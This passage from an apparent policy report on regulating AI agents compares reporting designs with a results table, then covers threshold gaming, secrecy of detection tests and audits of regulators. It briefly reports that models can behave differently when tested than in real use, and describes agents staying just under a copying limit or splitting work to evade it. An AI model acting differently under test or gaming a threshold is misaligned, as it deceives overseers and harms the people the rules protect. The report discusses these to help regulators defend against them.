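Ye and Steinhardt also prove a limit on abuse by an agent that wants to keep its reliability at two-thirds or more throughout. Under equal weighting, up to a third of its reports can be false, so it can file 33 false reports out of 100. Under the escalating design, it can file only five out of the same 100.

The researchers tested every design in 12 settings, combining each of the three markets with each of the four kinds of badly behaved agent. They scored each design by how well it removed agents that had broken a rule while sparing those that had not. A score of 1 means the design did no better than removing agents at random.

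| Design | First or second place, of 12 | Worse than chance, of 12 | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 0 | 5 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 3 | 1 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 6 | 1 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weight reports equally by record | 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Weight reports with escalating penalties | 11 | 0 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

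The escalating design was the most dependable. Removing false reporters scored highest in five settings, compared with four for the escalating design, and did especially well when agents had instructions to abuse the system. But it had the lowest score of all, 0.72, in the chatbot market with badly trained agents. A regulator that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect has good reason to prefer the escalating design. In eight of the 12 settings, the escalating design also needed less checking than the design that checks every report.

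Small differences between the scores mean little, because the table uses eight runs per setting. In a separate test of penalty factors with only four runs, the same escalating design scored 3.40 rather than the table's 2.76 in one setting, and 3.13 rather than 3.93 in another.

The escalating formula would also underrate honest reporters in a system that runs for years. Suppose an honest reporter is wrong 5% of the time. After 1,000 reports, 50 of them false, its reliability score is 952 / 4,778, or 0.20, about the same as the agent with three true and three false reports. The simulations were too short for this to matter. A regulator could avoid this by letting old mistakes expire.

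The experiments leave out much of what a regulator would face. Agents were either good or bad, the only penalty was removal, and the agents did not act for companies. The researchers did not test attacks on the checking model itself, and their proofs do not cover agents that coordinate their reports. The design also assumes that agents keep their identity. If a company can open new accounts, each starts with a reliability of two-thirds, no matter how many false reports the company has already filed.

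The safest approach for a public regulator is to have a report trigger a check rather than a restriction. Penalising every rejected report would especially harm whistleblowers, who often report only once and may have incomplete evidence.

### Meeting the threshold but not the purpose

Providers can also defeat a regulatory system without lying. In *threshold gaming*, they pass the regulator's test while still causing the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

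Suppose the system limits any agent that copies more than 1,000 records a minute, because fast copying may be theft. An agent that copies 990 a minute never triggers the limit but can take 59,400 records in an hour. A provider could also divide the work among five agents. A daily limit for each provider would prevent both tactics, though a thief who copies slowly enough could still stay below it.

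AI makes it easier for a company to find a new design that passes the test. In Jin and colleagues' model, when AI makes such redesigns cheaper for the company, the regulator has to do more to deter them.

One sign of gaming is an unusual number of results just below the threshold. If 40 providers report peak rates between 950 and 1,000 records a minute and only two report rates between 1,000 and 1,050, many of the 40 are probably adjusting to the limit. Some may have slowed their agents to comply, as the regulator intended, so the pattern doesn't prove wrongdoing. Inspectors should examine a few of these cases to see whether the harm has fallen too.

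A test can also fail because the model detects that it is being tested. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that models can behave differently in tests and in real use, which makes a one-time audit less reliable. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor. A regulator should therefore compare test results with records of what the agent did for real customers.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

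A regulator should publish its rules and penalties, because a company can't comply with a rule it doesn't know. The regulator can withhold some details of how it detects breaches. For example, it could announce that it tests chatbots for illegal medical advertising, but keep the exact questions secret and replace them regularly so that providers can't train their chatbots to pass the test.

How much a regulator should reveal about its enforcement depends on what it wants. California requires cities to publish where their speed cameras are and to put up signs before each one. Drivers may slow down only near the cameras, but the cities mostly place them on dangerous streets and near schools, where slowing down is most useful. If the aim were to reduce speeding everywhere, hidden cameras would probably work better. A visible limit on an AI agent's payments may be enough to protect customers,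 but a regulator that wants honest safety reports should not reveal which ones it will check.

An independent auditor should see everything about the detector that the regulator keeps secret from providers. If only the regulator can examine the detector, outsiders can't discover whether it misreads one type of log or treats one group of providers unfairly.

### Independent checks on the regulator

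Officials can abuse the system as well. They could lower a threshold to punish a company that criticised them, or cancel flags against a company they favour. An auditor can look for this in the logs. With two independent detectors, only about 4% of flags are false, so staff should cancel about two of every 50. If they cancelled ten of 50 flags against one provider, the probability of at least that many being false by chance would be less than one in 10,000. The cause could still be innocent, such as a detector that misreads that provider's records, but the auditor would have good reason to ask staff why they cancelled so many.

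No single official should be able to change a threshold or exempt a provider. The system could require two people to approve each change, and it could immediately send the auditor a copy so that nobody can delete the record later.

The people who supply and check the system should not profit from finding more breaches. A vendor paid per flag earns as much from a false alarm as from a real breach. The California Legislature therefore prohibited cities from paying camera suppliers per notice or with a share of the fines. It also requires an independent laboratory to calibrate each camera at least once a year. The examiners who hear drivers' challenges must be separate from the staff who issue notices, and the examiners' pay can't depend on how many notices they uphold.

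The EU's farm checks are tested less independently, because each country tests its own system. The European Court of Auditors, which is independent of those countries, has also examined the technology. According to *European Court of Auditors*, a summary of its report, the court found that obstacles still prevented wider use and that countries had been slower to apply satellites to environmental and climate requirements. These findings about use are helpful, but they don't show how often the technology is wrong.

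How thoroughly a system is checked can depend on what it is allowed to do. A report for ACUS (2024) recommends honest assessments of pilot projects and cites Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, under which an agency's duties increase with the risk of its system. Similarly, a regulator could have its own staff review a system that only sends warnings and have an outside auditor test one that restricts or fines companies.

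The auditor should choose its own sample, including systems that the software never flagged, and submit test cases without telling the regulator. The auditor should also publish the error rates. It should be able to suspend an automatic power if the software fails the test, since a regulator that depends on the software to handle its workload may be reluctant to switch it off. During a suspension, the software could still flag cases for human inspectors. Only the regulator should be able to restore the power, and only after the corrected version has passed a new test.
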